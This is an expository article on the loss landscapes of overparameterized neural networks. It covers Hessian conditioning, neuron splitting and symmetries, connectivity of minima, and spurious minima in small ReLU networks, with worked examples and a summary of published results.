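# Which minima exist in overparameterized neural networks, and which ones gradient descent reaches

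## What is a well-conditioned minimum, and what does proving that one exists leave open?

A neural network computes a function that depends on a long list of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Training is the search for parameter values with which the network fits a set of examples. The quantity that training lowers is the training loss: the gap between the network's output and the correct answer, averaged over the examples. With N examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), squared error and parameters θ, it is

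L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ½‖f(θ, xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

A global minimum is a parameter setting with the lowest possible training loss, which is usually zero for a large network. A local minimum is a setting that no nearby setting improves on. A local minimum is called spurious if its loss is higher than that of the global minimum.

Nobody can find the minima of a large network by algebra, so training goes step by step. Gradient descent computes the gradient ∇L, the vector of slopes of the loss in each parameter, and moves a short way against it:

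θ ← θ − η∇L(θ)

The number η is the step size, or learning rate. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, in which the parameters move downhill continuously. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the form in common use, estimates the gradient from a minibatch, which is a small random subset of the examples. This makes each step faster to compute but somewhat noisy.

Large networks have many global minima, often infinitely many. Gradient descent settles easily into some of them but not others, and proving that the easy ones exist does not prove that training ends at one.

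### Two senses of "overparameterized"

An overparameterized network has more capacity than it needs, and researchers measure that need in two ways. In *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks*, Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) call a network overparameterized if its layers have more neurons than the function it has to learn requires. *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* (2025) compares the network with the data instead. Fitting N examples with q outputs each means satisfying qN equations, and the network is overparameterized if its number of parameters D exceeds qN.

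A network can meet either condition without the other. In one experiment by Sareen and colleagues, a "student" network with 64 hidden neurons learns to copy a "teacher" with 8. The student is eight times wider than necessary, but it receives fresh inputs at every training step, so the examples soon outnumber its thousand or so weights.

A small network shows the opposite case. It has one input, one hidden neuron that passes its input on unchanged, and one output, so f(x) = a·w·x, and it is trained on the single example x = 1, y = 1. Even at the smallest possible width, it has two parameters for one equation. The loss is ½(aw − 1)², so every point on the curve aw = 1 is a global minimum. More generally, when D exceeds qN, the zero-loss settings, if there are any, form a surface of dimension D − qN for all but exceptional data sets.

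### Measuring the curvature at a minimum

The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. At a minimum, its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. The largest eigenvalue is the sharpness, and a flat minimum has low sharpness. The condition number, written k below, is the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest nonzero one. A minimum is well conditioned if k is small, which means the loss curves about equally in every direction where it curves at all.

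k depends on only two eigenvalues, so a single outlier can dominate it. Sareen and colleagues therefore also use an average-case conditioning ratio, the arithmetic mean of the positive eigenvalues divided by their geometric mean. This ratio equals 1 when they are all equal and grows as they spread out. For example, if a minimum has a hundred positive eigenvalues, one of them 100 and the others 1, k is 100 but the ratio is only about 1.9. If fifty are 100 and fifty are 1, k is still 100 but the ratio is about 5.

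Both definitions skip the zero eigenvalues. They have to in an overparameterized network, where counting them would make every condition number infinite and every geometric mean zero. In the network f(x) = a·w·x, for example, the Hessian at a minimum has eigenvalue a² + w² in the direction across the curve of minima and zero in the direction along it. More generally, the Hessian at a zero-loss point has at most qN nonzero eigenvalues, so when D > qN some are always zero. Extra width also produces zeros, because a wide network can redistribute a computation among its neurons without changing its function. The loss is the same at every point along such a direction, so there is no particular point to converge to.

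### What the condition number costs

The effect on speed is easiest to see when the loss is exactly quadratic. Place the minimum at the origin and line up the axes with the Hessian's eigenvectors. A gradient step then multiplies the error along an axis with eigenvalue λ by 1 − ηλ. The error shrinks along every axis only if η is below 2 divided by the sharpness, and the slowest axis sets the overall pace. As *Practical Topics in Optimization* (2025) derives, the best fixed step makes the steepest and the shallowest axis shrink equally fast:

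η = 2/(λ_max + λ_min), with error factor (k − 1)/(k + 1) per step

For the loss ½(100x² + y²), k = 100 and the best step size is 2/101. Each update multiplies x by −99/101 and y by 99/101, so x changes sign at every step while y slowly approaches zero. Cutting the error a hundredfold takes 231 steps. For ½(2x² + y²), where k = 2, each update with the best step size cuts the error to a third of its size, so the same reduction takes 5 steps. When k = 1, one step reaches the minimum.

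Choosing the best step size requires knowing both extreme eigenvalues, which nobody does in practice. The cautious choice η = 1/λ_max gives a factor of 1 − 1/k, and at k = 100 the same improvement then takes 459 steps. Momentum reduces this count by adding a fraction of the previous move to each new one. In *Introduction to stochastic gradient methods*, Weissmann (2026) shows that on a quadratic, momentum replaces k by its square root in the long-run rate, which lowers the count at k = 100 to roughly 23. Weissmann also restates Yurii Nesterov's lower bound, which shows that no method that builds its steps from gradients alone can guarantee a better rate on every problem with the same k. Conditioning therefore limits all such methods, including those with momentum.

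A network's loss is not quadratic, and its minima form surfaces instead of isolated points. Kassing and Kruse (2026) proved in *Optimal Asymptotic Rates for (Stochastic) Gradient Descent under the Local PL-Condition* that near a suitable surface of minima, movement along the surface becomes negligible in the long run, and gradient descent converges at the same rate as on a quadratic with the same nonzero curvatures. This result justifies leaving the zero curvatures out of the calculation.

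The theorem applies only once the parameters enter a neighbourhood of the surface, and does not cover how they get there. It also requires the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PL) condition, under which the squared length of the gradient is at least a fixed multiple of the excess loss. The loss x⁴ violates this condition because its second derivative is zero at the minimum even though the loss rises on either side, and gradient descent becomes very slow as it approaches the minimum. A zero eigenvalue is harmless if and only if the loss stays constant along the corresponding direction.

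### Flat, well conditioned, and good on new data

Sharpness is an absolute size and the condition number k is a ratio, so either can be small without the other. The loss ½(0.01x² + 0.0001y²) has a flat minimum, with sharpness 0.01, but k = 100, so gradient descent again needs 231 steps. The minimum of ½(1000x² + 500y²) is a hundred thousand times sharper but has k = 2, so 5 steps are enough if the step size is small enough for that sharpness. Multiplying a loss by a constant multiplies the sharpness by that constant and doesn't change k.

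Neither the sharpness nor the condition number k measures generalisation, which is good performance on data outside the training set. The network f(x) = a·w·x has sharpness 2 at the minimum a = w = 1 and about 100 at a = 10, w = 0.1, but both settings compute f(x) = x, so they perform identically on any data. The condition number can also change while the function stays the same. In a network with two such pairs of weights, each with its own input, output and training example, k is 1 when both pairs are at (1, 1). If one pair is at (10, 0.1) instead, the nonzero eigenvalues are in a ratio of about 100 to 2, so k is about 50.

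Minima with the same curvature can also compute different functions. Let f(x₁, x₂) = θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂, and let the only training example be the input (1, 0) with answer 1. Any setting with θ₁ = 1 fits it perfectly, whatever θ₂ is, and the Hessian is the same at all these minima. If the true rule is "answer x₁", the minimum with θ₂ = 0 is right everywhere and the one with θ₂ = 50 is wrong on almost every new input.

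These cases are constructed, and in practice the properties may still occur together. In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) describe the tendency of flat minima to generalise better as fairly robust, despite known counterexamples. Sareen and colleagues suspect the reason is that wide minima represent simpler functions, which generalise. Either way, this is a correlation to be explained, and evidence about one property cannot replace evidence about another.

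### Existence, arrival and selection

Explanations of why large networks train well often conflate three increasingly strong claims. The existence claim is that the network has a good minimum, such as a well-conditioned one. The arrival claim is that the optimizer reaches some global minimum from ordinary starting points. The selection claim is that the global minimum it reaches is a good one.

Sareen and colleagues proved that well-conditioned minima exist. Their argument uses neuron splitting, which replaces one neuron with several copies that together produce the same output. They write, "Our analysis is an existence result", but also suggest that optimizers tend to bypass badly conditioned minima because these are harder to reach and harder to converge to. That suggestion is about which minima optimizers select, so it needs evidence beyond the existence proof.

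Proving that a good minimum exists leaves open whether gradient descent reaches it. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that a network able to represent a function need not find it by training. Parity functions are the standard example. The input is a string of n bits, and the correct output depends on whether a hidden subset of them contains an odd number of ones. A small network can compute any such function exactly, so a global minimum exists. But on random inputs, parities over different subsets are uncorrelated, and the average gradient carries almost no information about which subset is correct. As Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, gradient descent cannot learn the whole class in a number of steps polynomial in n, at least in the standard model where it has access to the data only through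 averages of limited precision.

Spurious minima are sometimes the reason training fails. Huang, Loureiro and Sarao Mannelli (2026), in *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape*, found that they attract SGD in small teacher–student networks, where a perfect solution exists by construction. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which combine their inputs through a tree of simple multiplicative maps and can express parity. They proved that every local minimum of minimum norm is global in these models, yet parity remains hard for them. They attribute the difficulty to a kind of saddle point, where the gradient vanishes although the loss still falls in some direction. The surface around these saddle points becomes flatter as n grows.

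Wang (2026), in *Convergence of Gradient Descent for General Neural Network Architectures*, comes closer to proving that gradient descent reaches a global minimum, but does not prove it. For a broad family of networks, transformers included, Wang proved that gradient descent approaches a stationary point (a point of zero gradient) from almost every start, and that every stationary point outside a certain set of zero volume is a global minimum. The parameters may still approach a stationary point inside that set. Gradient descent can approach a set of zero volume from a region of any size, just as it approaches the single lowest point of a bowl from everywhere on the sides.

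Even in the two-pair network described above, gradient flow can reach a global minimum that is not well-conditioned. Gradient flow on ½(aw − 1)² keeps a² − w² constant, so a pair that starts at (0.5, 0.5) ends at (1, 1), while one that starts at (10, 0) ends close to (10, 0.1). If the two pairs start at those two points, training drives the loss to zero at a minimum with k of about 50, although a minimum with k = 1 exists. Many of the best-known convergence theorems do not rule out this outcome. *On the global convergence of gradient flow for wide shallow models* (2026) describes results under which gradient flow, given enough neurons and a start that densely covers the parameter space, can converge only to global minimizers. These results constrain the loss at the minimizer but not the curvature there. More generally, *Fit without fear* (Belkin, 2021) notes that the solution reached depends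 on the specifics of the optimization process, and that some but not all of the perfectly fitting solutions generalise.

### Two meanings of "basin"

Arguments about arrival and selection often depend on the size of a minimum's "basin", which can mean either a low-loss region or a basin of attraction. A low-loss region is a connected set of parameters around a minimum where the loss stays below a chosen level. A basin of attraction is the set of starting points from which a given optimizer ends at a given minimum, or at one of a given set of minima. Scherlis and Belrose reserve "basin" for the region that flows towards low loss, and note that earlier work on volume used it for the points near a minimum with loss below a cutoff. *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models* (2025) uses it in a third sense, for the region around a trained model where benchmark performance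 holds steady, which is closer to a low-loss region.

The low-loss region and the basin of attraction can differ greatly. For the loss ½(aw − 1)², the points with a loss below 0.005 form two thin bands, one along each branch of the curve aw = 1. Under gradient flow, every starting point with a + w > 0 ends on the branch where both weights are positive, so that branch's basin of attraction is half the plane. The basin of the single minimum (1, 1) is only the line of points with a = w > 0, which has zero area. Because the chance of landing on one exact minimum is generally zero, *A Dynamical Systems Perspective on the Analysis of Neural Networks* defines reachability in the overparameterized case through neighbourhoods. A minimum counts as stable if, for every patch of the surface around it, the starting points that lead into that patch have positive volume.

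A minimum's basin of attraction also depends on the optimizer. On the loss ½·1000x², gradient descent with a step size of 0.001 reaches the minimum from any starting point. With a step size of 0.01, each update multiplies x by −9, so the basin contains only the minimum itself. The low-loss region is the same in both cases, so its size alone does not determine the probability that training ends there.

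## What has been proved about well-conditioned minima in wider networks?

The existence of well-conditioned minima is the most firmly proved of the three claims. Sareen and colleagues take a narrow network at a zero-loss minimum, widen it without changing its function, and derive exactly how the Hessian changes. The wide network is also at a global minimum, because it computes the same function, but its curvatures can be much more even.

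### Splitting a neuron

A hidden neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies a fixed function σ (the activation), and multiplies the result by its outgoing weights. With one input x, an incoming weight w and an outgoing weight a, it contributes a·σ(wx) to the output.

Splitting the neuron after the activation replaces it with m copies that keep the incoming weight w and have outgoing weights α₁a, …, αₘa, where the shares α₁, …, αₘ add up to 1. Each copy computes σ(wx), so together they still contribute a·σ(wx) for any activation σ. Simsek, Ged and colleagues (2021) had already studied how the symmetries of a widened network generate stationary points in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks*. Sareen and colleagues add an analysis of the curvature at these points.

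Splitting before the activation divides the incoming weight instead. The copies have incoming weights α₁w, …, αₘw, and each keeps the whole outgoing weight a. This preserves the function only if σ(α₁z) + … + σ(αₘz) = σ(z) for every z. ReLU, which returns z when z is positive and zero otherwise, meets this condition for any positive αᵢ that add up to 1. The square of ReLU meets it for any positive αᵢ whose squares add up to 1. The sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, cannot meet it because the condition requires σ(0) = 0, and the sigmoid equals ½ at zero.

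In both cases, split weights have their value divided among the copies, and duplicated weights keep their full value in every copy. A split after the activation splits the outgoing weights and duplicates the incoming ones, while a split before the activation does the reverse.

### From gradients to the new Hessian

After a split, a small change to one copy of a split weight has the same effect on the output as in the narrow network, so its gradient is unchanged. A small change to one copy of a duplicated weight has only αᵢ times the original effect, because the copy carries only that share of the neuron's contribution, so its gradient is multiplied by αᵢ.

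To first order, then, changes to the wide network's weights act like these changes to the narrow network's weights (written for a split after the activation):

Δa = Δa₁ + … + Δaₘ

Δw = α₁Δw₁ + … + αₘΔwₘ

Let B be the matrix of these coefficients, with a row for each weight of the narrow network and a column for each weight of the wide one. With squared error, the Hessian has two parts. The first depends only on the first derivatives of the network's output, and the second multiplies its second derivatives by the remaining errors. At zero loss there are no errors, so only the first part is left, and the new Hessian is

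H′ = BᵀHB

For any two matrices X and Y of matching shapes, XY and YX have the same nonzero eigenvalues. The nonzero eigenvalues of BᵀHB are therefore those of HBBᵀ, or HK with K = BBᵀ. The matrix K is diagonal because each weight in the wide network is a copy of only one weight in the narrow one. Its diagonal entries are:

- 1 for a weight that the split does not touch
- m for a split weight
- α₁² + … + αₘ² for a duplicated weight, which is 1/m when the shares are equal

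If H has full rank, meaning no zero eigenvalues, then H′ has the same number of positive eigenvalues as H, plus one zero eigenvalue for each additional weight.

Numerical analysts call multiplication by such a K diagonal preconditioning, and use it to make the curvatures more even by rescaling each variable separately. Splitting gives less control, because all the split weights of a neuron get one factor and all its duplicated weights get another. Sareen and colleagues show that even giving each outgoing weight its own set of shares does not allow separate control over individual incoming weights.

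### Curvatures of 1 and 16

Suppose a neuron's outgoing weight has curvature 1, its incoming weight has curvature 16, and the two do not interact. Then H = diag(1, 16), and its condition number is k = 16. Splitting the neuron evenly into four copies after the activation gives K = diag(4, ¼), so HK = diag(4, 4) and the condition number falls to 1.

The full 8 × 8 Hessian gives the same answer. The block for the four outgoing weights is all ones, so its eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0. The block for the four incoming weights has the same eigenvalues, because each entry is 16 · ¼ · ¼ = 1. Before the split, gradient descent with the best fixed step size needs 37 steps to cut the error a hundredfold on the quadratic approximation of the loss, while after the split it reaches the minimum in one step.

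### The pseudo-determinant and the trace

Two summaries of the Hessian show how far this improvement extends. The pseudo-determinant is the product of the nonzero eigenvalues. It is 16 both before and after the split in the example. In general, if H has full rank, a split multiplies it by the determinant of K. For a neuron with s split and d duplicated weights, this factor is

det K = mˢ(α₁² + … + αₘ²)ᵈ

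When s = d, an even split makes the factor 1. Any uneven split makes it larger, because numbers with a fixed sum have the smallest sum of squares when they are equal. For example, with two copies and shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the factor is 2 × 0.82 = 1.64 for each pair of split and duplicated weights. A larger pseudo-determinant means a smaller low-loss region, measured across the curved directions.

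The condition s = d is restrictive. For example, a neuron with ten incoming weights and one outgoing weight has s = 1 and d = 10 when it splits after the activation, so splitting it evenly into two divides the pseudo-determinant by 512.

The trace is the sum of the eigenvalues, which equals the sum of the Hessian's diagonal entries. Let S be the total of these entries for the split weights, D the total for the duplicated weights, and R the total for all the others. After an even split,

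Tr(H′) = R + mS + D/m

The trace is lowest at m = √(D/S) copies. In the example, this is 4 copies, and the trace falls from 17 to 8. A split lowers the trace only if m is below D/S. Since a split makes at least two copies, it can help only if D is more than twice S. If S is larger than D, splitting after the activation raises the trace, but a ReLU network can then split before the activation, which swaps the roles of the two groups. For a given number of copies, equal shares give the lowest trace.

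Together, these two results control the average-case conditioning ratio. An even split with s = d keeps the geometric mean of the positive eigenvalues fixed, so any fall in the trace lowers the ratio by the same proportion. In the example, the ratio falls from 2.125 to 1.

The condition number can rise even when the average-case ratio falls. For example, a neuron might have three outgoing weights with curvatures 40, 1 and 1, and three incoming weights with curvatures 50, 50 and 1, with no interactions between the weights. Splitting it evenly into two neurons changes the outgoing curvatures to 80, 2 and 2 and the incoming curvatures to 25, 25 and 0.5. The trace falls from 143 to 134.5 and the average-case ratio from about 3.50 to 3.29, but the condition number k rises from 50 to 160.

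### When splitting cannot help

The benefit also depends on how the weights interact. Let both weights have curvature 1, and let the off-diagonal entries of H be 0.9. The eigenvalues are 1.9 and 0.1, so k = 19. An even split into two gives a matrix HK with the same eigenvalues as

[ 2  0.9 ]
[ 0.9  ½ ]

These are about 2.42 and 0.078, so k rises to about 31. With four copies, k is about 93. Uneven shares do not help either, because no diagonal K brings k below 19 for this matrix.

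The two matrices have different eigenvectors. For diag(1, 16), they point along the axes, so each eigenvalue is the curvature along a single weight, and rescaling that weight changes it. In the second matrix, the steep direction changes both weights together and the shallow direction changes them in opposite directions. The loss contours are long ellipses at 45 degrees to the axes, and stretching them along the axes cannot make them round. Splitting works best when the Hessian's eigenvectors are nearly axis-aligned and the largest and smallest eigenvalues correspond to weights that K scales differently.

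In this case, the wide network still has a minimum with k = 19 if the activation satisfies σ(0) = 0, as tanh does, because an extra neuron whose weights are all zero adds only zero eigenvalues to the Hessian. But the splitting construction does not produce a better-conditioned minimum.

Sareen and colleagues measured how well eigenvectors align with the parameter axes in an image classifier and two small transformers that predict the characters of *Alice in Wonderland*. For each of the leading 1,000 eigenvectors v, they computed 1/Σvᵢ⁴, which estimates how many parameters v is spread over. A vector with equal weight on exactly ten parameters scores 10, and a random direction scores about a third of the total number of parameters. The measured eigenvectors scored lower than random directions, so they were partly aligned with the axes. The alignment was strongest for the largest eigenvalues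 and weakened towards the random level as the eigenvalues got smaller. This support is incomplete because the measurements cover only the leading eigenvectors, while the condition number depends just as much on the smallest nonzero eigenvalue.

In one of the transformers, the leading eigenvectors concentrated on biases, which are constants the network adds to the signal passing between layers. These biases do not belong to any hidden neuron, so splitting hidden neurons leaves their entries in K at 1.

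### Tests at zero loss

Sareen and colleagues checked the formula on a trained network by having a student with three hidden neurons copy a teacher with two. With the activation they used, which comes from Simsek and colleagues' work, every global minimum of this problem is related to the teacher by a symmetry. They trained with L-BFGS, an optimizer that estimates curvature from successive gradients, because it can bring a small network to essentially zero loss.

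One student neuron reproduced the teacher neuron with incoming weight −1. The other two had incoming weights of about 3, like the second teacher neuron, and their outgoing weights of 6.62 and 3.38 added up to its outgoing weight of 10. The formula's predicted Hessian matched the measured one to within 0.03% in trace, pseudo-determinant and average-case ratio.

The agreement confirms the formula and shows that an optimizer can end at a solution where two student neurons divide the weight of one teacher neuron. But the choice of activation already guaranteed that any zero-loss student would belong to the teacher's family of symmetric copies, and the loss does not depend on how the two neurons divide the weight. Their shares in this run were about 0.66 and 0.34. For a neuron with one input weight and one output weight, this makes the pseudo-determinant about 10% higher than an even split would.

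A student with ten neurons also formed two clusters around the teacher's two neurons, but two neurons were left over. These two had the same incoming weight and opposite outgoing weights, so their outputs cancelled. The formula H′ = BᵀHB does not cover such pairs. Changing only one of the outgoing weights adds a new function to the output, which generally creates a positive eigenvalue that does not come from the teacher's Hessian. The preconditioning theorem therefore describes networks made by splitting neurons, but a trained network may contain other kinds of spare neurons.

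In a larger test with sigmoid neurons, Sareen and colleagues widened a network directly from 32 to 187 neurons by applying the symmetry transformation. The predicted and measured Hessians agreed almost exactly. This supports the algebra at a larger scale, but because the wide network did not come from training, it provides no evidence about which minima an optimizer reaches.

### The same family contains badly conditioned minima

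Splitting can also make conditioning much worse. The shares must add up to 1, but after the activation they can be negative or very large. In the earlier example with curvatures of 1 and 16, splitting the neuron into two copies with shares of 11 and −10 leaves the function unchanged but creates two large outgoing weights that nearly cancel. The sum of squared shares is 221, so the curvatures become 2 and 3,536. This raises k from 16 to 1,768, and more extreme shares raise it without limit.

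Splitting equally into too many copies can also produce a badly conditioned minimum. With 100 equal copies, the curvatures become 100 and 0.16, so k = 625. Any proof that uses this symmetry to show that well-conditioned minima exist therefore also shows that badly conditioned ones do.

ReLU networks also have a rescaling symmetry, which requires no extra width. Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights by a positive number λ and dividing its outgoing weights by λ leaves the function unchanged. This rescaling divides the loss's curvature along the incoming weights by λ² and multiplies its curvature along the outgoing weights by λ². The two-pair network described earlier has the same symmetry, which is why its condition number could change while its function stayed the same.

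Rescaling also weakens the case for width in ReLU networks. An even split into m copies after the activation has the same matrix K as a rescaling with λ = √m, so it produces the same nonzero eigenvalues. For example, starting from a = w = 1, splitting the network f(x) = a·w·x into four gives a nonzero eigenvalue of 4.25, and so does rescaling it to w = 2, a = ½. A ReLU network can therefore get any improvement that even splits provide by rescaling at its original width. The theorem gives a stronger reason to add width when the activation, such as the sigmoid, has no rescaling symmetry.

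### What the proof assumes

The formula for H′ assumes a loss of exactly zero. If errors remain, the second derivatives of the output also contribute to the Hessian, and they do not transform through B the way the first derivatives do. Sareen and colleagues leave the case of small but nonzero loss to future work.

The condition can be relaxed slightly, because the formula holds whenever the part of the Hessian that depends on errors is zero. Arjevani (2026), in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning*, proves that this can happen even with noisy answers, under some regularity conditions. With squared error, this requires the network's output for each input to equal the average answer for that input. The result applies to the expected loss over the whole data distribution, not the training loss on a finite sample.

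The pseudo-determinant results also assume that the narrow network's Hessian has full rank. It cannot if the narrow network already has more parameters than the data supply equations, or if the network has a rescaling symmetry. For example, the Hessian of the network f(x) = a·w·x at a = w = 1 has only one nonzero eigenvalue, 2, and splitting the neuron evenly into two raises it to 2.5. With a full-rank Hessian and s = d, the split would have left the pseudo-determinant unchanged. Without full rank, the trace formula and the link between H′ and HK still hold, but the geometric mean is no longer fixed.

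Arjevani's results suggest that full-rank Hessians are rare in ReLU networks. In networks with two hidden layers, rescaling generically produces one zero eigenvalue per hidden neuron at every stationary point, whatever the data. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, adds at least one more zero eigenvalue for each neuron in the last hidden layer, because adding the same amount to every output score leaves this loss unchanged.

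Other zero eigenvalues of the Hessian come from redundancy that the splitting theory does not consider. Arjevani studied a network with d inputs and two hidden layers of d neurons, trained to add up the positive parts of its inputs, a task that needs only one hidden layer. At the global minima studied, at least d(d + 2) of the 2d² + 3d + 1 eigenvalues are zero. For d = 10, that is 120 out of 231. Sareen and colleagues analyze only symmetries that come from width, not depth, and in transformers their analysis applies directly only to the fully connected blocks.

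### From existence to reachability

Sareen and colleagues say they prove only that well-conditioned minima exist. They also bound the probability of starting near a global minimum and measure the conditioning of trained networks of different widths, but neither amounts to a proof of convergence. They argue informally that training should end at the better-conditioned minima. They suggest that optimizers bypass badly conditioned minima, which are harder to reach and to converge to, and that noise in stochastic gradients adds to this selection by destabilising convergence in sharp, badly conditioned regions. They also claim that, in practice, it is enough to stop early in the region around a well-conditioned minimum, and that extra width makes such regions more abundant.

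## How are minima arranged, and are there traps among them?

The global minima of an overparameterized network often form a single connected set. Spurious minima can also exist, and in some small networks most runs of gradient descent end in one. Whether an optimizer can bypass a spurious minimum depends on the shape of the loss around it.

### The dimension of the solution set

For a network with D parameters and one output, each of the N examples usually removes one dimension from the set of solutions, leaving the surface of dimension D − N described earlier. Cooper (2018) proved in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* that when activations are smooth and D > N, the solutions, if any exist, form a smooth surface of that dimension, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the answers yᵢ.

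The network f(x) = a·w·x shows why that small change to the answers can be necessary. If the only training example is x = 1, y = 0, the solutions satisfy aw = 0, so they form two lines that cross at the origin instead of a smooth curve. Changing the answer to 0.001 turns the cross into a hyperbola, which is smooth. The proof relies on Sard's theorem, which implies that the answers allowing such crossings have zero volume among all possible answers.

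Where the N equations are independent, the Hessian has exactly N positive eigenvalues, the most it can have. The theorem does not bound their size, so it gives no information about sharpness or conditioning.

Cooper also proved that solutions exist if the last hidden layer has at least N neurons and the activation is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. The construction projects the inputs onto a line and, for each example, sets one neuron to switch on just before it. That neuron is inactive on all earlier examples, so its outgoing weight can be chosen to fit the new example without changing the network's output on the earlier ones. *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks* (2020) suggests that solutions also exist with far fewer than N neurons in the last hidden layer.

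### When the minima form one piece

A solution set of high dimension can still have separate pieces. The solutions of aw = 1 form two branches, and any path from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through a point where aw = 0 and the loss is ½. A second hidden neuron joins the branches. The network is then f(x) = (a₁w₁ + a₂w₂)x. Starting from a₁ = w₁ = 1, a₂ = 0 and w₂ = 1, the following path keeps the loss at zero:

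1. Lower a₁ to 0 while raising a₂ to 1, so that the second neuron takes over.
2. Move w₁ from 1 to −1, which has no effect while a₁ is 0.
3. Lower a₁ to −1 while lowering a₂ back to 0.

Simsek and colleagues studied a network that needs all its neurons to reach zero loss and has only one zero-loss solution, apart from reorderings of its neurons. With a single hidden layer of r neurons, these reorderings give r! separate minima. They proved that adding one neuron to each hidden layer connects all the minima, because the extra neuron lets the others swap places while the loss stays at zero.

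A stronger property is that every sublevel set is connected. A sublevel set contains all the parameter settings whose loss is at most some chosen value. *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2019) proved this property for networks whose first hidden layer has at least 2N neurons, under some conditions on the other layers and the activation. Leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small positive constant, satisfies the activation condition. *A Note on Connectivity of Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning* (Nguyen, 2021) lowered the requirement to N + 1 neurons and showed that N can be too few.

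The core of the 2019 proof covers training examples whose inputs are linearly independent. The first layer can then be adjusted to produce any desired outputs, as long as the later layers' weight matrices have full rank. To connect two networks, the proof first moves the later layers of one to match those of the other, while adjusting its first layer to keep the outputs fixed. It then moves both networks' outputs in straight lines towards a common, better set of outputs. The loss is a convex function of the outputs, so it never rises above its starting value along either line. The argument extends to other data when the network has a wide hidden layer.

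These widths are large. A data set of 50,000 images would require a first layer of 50,001 neurons.

### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Experiments have found connections in networks that do not meet such conditions. Sun, Li and colleagues (2020), in *The Global Landscape of Neural Networks*, describe two methods for joining separately trained networks. Draxler and colleagues searched for the path whose highest loss is as low as possible. Garipov and colleagues minimised the average loss along a curve such as

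θ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ψ + t²θ₂

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the trained networks and SGD adjusts the bend ψ. They applied this to a 164-layer image classifier. In the plane through three separately trained solutions, each solution lay in its own dip, with higher loss between them. A curve with a suitable bend nevertheless joined two of them at almost constant loss. Researchers call this mode connectivity.

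*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) reports a more reliable method for finding low-loss paths between networks, and proposes that such paths may join all networks trained by SGD. This remains a hypothesis, since a successful search shows only that two particular networks are connected.

The searches also fix both endpoints in advance, whereas an optimizer has no second endpoint to guide it. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found that curvature along such paths increases away from the endpoints. This pushes noisy training back towards an endpoint, even where the loss is nearly flat along the path. Two solutions can therefore belong to the same connected set without an optimizer moving from one to the other.

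### Connected sets can still contain traps

If every sublevel set is connected, each starting point has a path to the lowest losses that never rises above the starting loss. This rules out a spurious minimum that is strictly lower than everything around it. But as Nguyen notes, it does not ensure that gradient descent reaches a global minimum. For example, a one-parameter loss that falls, stays level for a stretch and then falls again has only connected sublevel sets, but gradient descent that starts above the level stretch stops there because the gradient is zero.

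Sun and colleagues give an example with one hidden neuron. The network is f(x) = v·φ(wx), with φ(z) = −(z − 1)²/8, and the only training example is x = 1, y = 1. At w = 1 the output is zero for every v. If v is positive, changing w makes the output negative, which is further from the correct answer, so every point with w = 1 and v > 0 is a spurious minimum. Lowering v below zero and then changing w leads out of the minimum without ever raising the loss, but gradient descent does not follow this path because the gradient is zero at these points.

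Gradient flow keeps v² − ½(w − 1)² constant, so every starting point with v > |w − 1|/√2 ends at one of these minima. Such points make up about 30% of the plane.

Widening a network does not always remove these flat traps. Sun and colleagues report that when the last hidden layer has at least N neurons, no bounded set of spurious minima can lie strictly below its surroundings, but this does not rule out flat ones. For sigmoid networks of any width and any three or more distinct one-dimensional inputs, some choice of target outputs creates a spurious minimum.

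### Spurious minima in small ReLU networks

In *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*, Safran and Shamir (2017) proved that traps also exist in a simple teacher–student problem. The teacher sums the outputs of k ReLU neurons with perpendicular weight vectors of length 1. The student has the same form, and the inputs follow a standard Gaussian distribution. The loss is averaged over that distribution, so no finite width exceeds the number of examples, and the results based on N do not apply.

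Their proof starts with an ordinary run of gradient descent that stops at a point θ with positive loss and a gradient of almost zero. A computer then calculates three bounds with guaranteed precision: the gradient's length is at most ε, every Hessian eigenvalue is at least λ > 0, and the third-order term is at most B. For a step of length t in any direction u,

L(θ + tu) ≥ L(θ) − εt + ½λt² − (B/6)t³

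If ε is small enough, the right-hand side exceeds L(θ) at some small distance t. The loss is then higher everywhere on the sphere of radius t around θ than at θ, so there is a local minimum inside the sphere. A further bound shows that the loss at this minimum is above zero. Safran and Shamir verified such minima for students with the same number of neurons as the teacher, at every size from 6 to 20, and for several students with one more neuron than the teacher.

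To measure how often gradient descent reaches these minima, they ran it from 1,000 random starting points for each pair of sizes up to 20. The table gives the share of runs that ended at a verified spurious minimum.

| Teacher neurons | Student of equal width | Student with one extra neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.3% | none found |
| 8 | 12.6% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 34.6% | 0.1% |
| 12 | 58.5% | 0.3% |
| 14 | 73.6% | 5.5% |
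| 16 | 85.1% | 18% |
| 18 | 90% | 36.9% |
| 19 | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| 20 | 94% | not tested |

With two or more extra neurons, no run ended at a spurious minimum. Zero failures in 1,000 runs is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. The steep rise in the last column suggests that a fixed number of extra neurons may not be enough for larger teachers.

In the bad minimum found at k = 6, five student neurons nearly match five of the teacher's neurons. The sixth points away from the remaining teacher neuron, and the other five each lean slightly towards that teacher neuron to compensate. Any small change to this arrangement raises the loss.

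### How an extra neuron opens a way out

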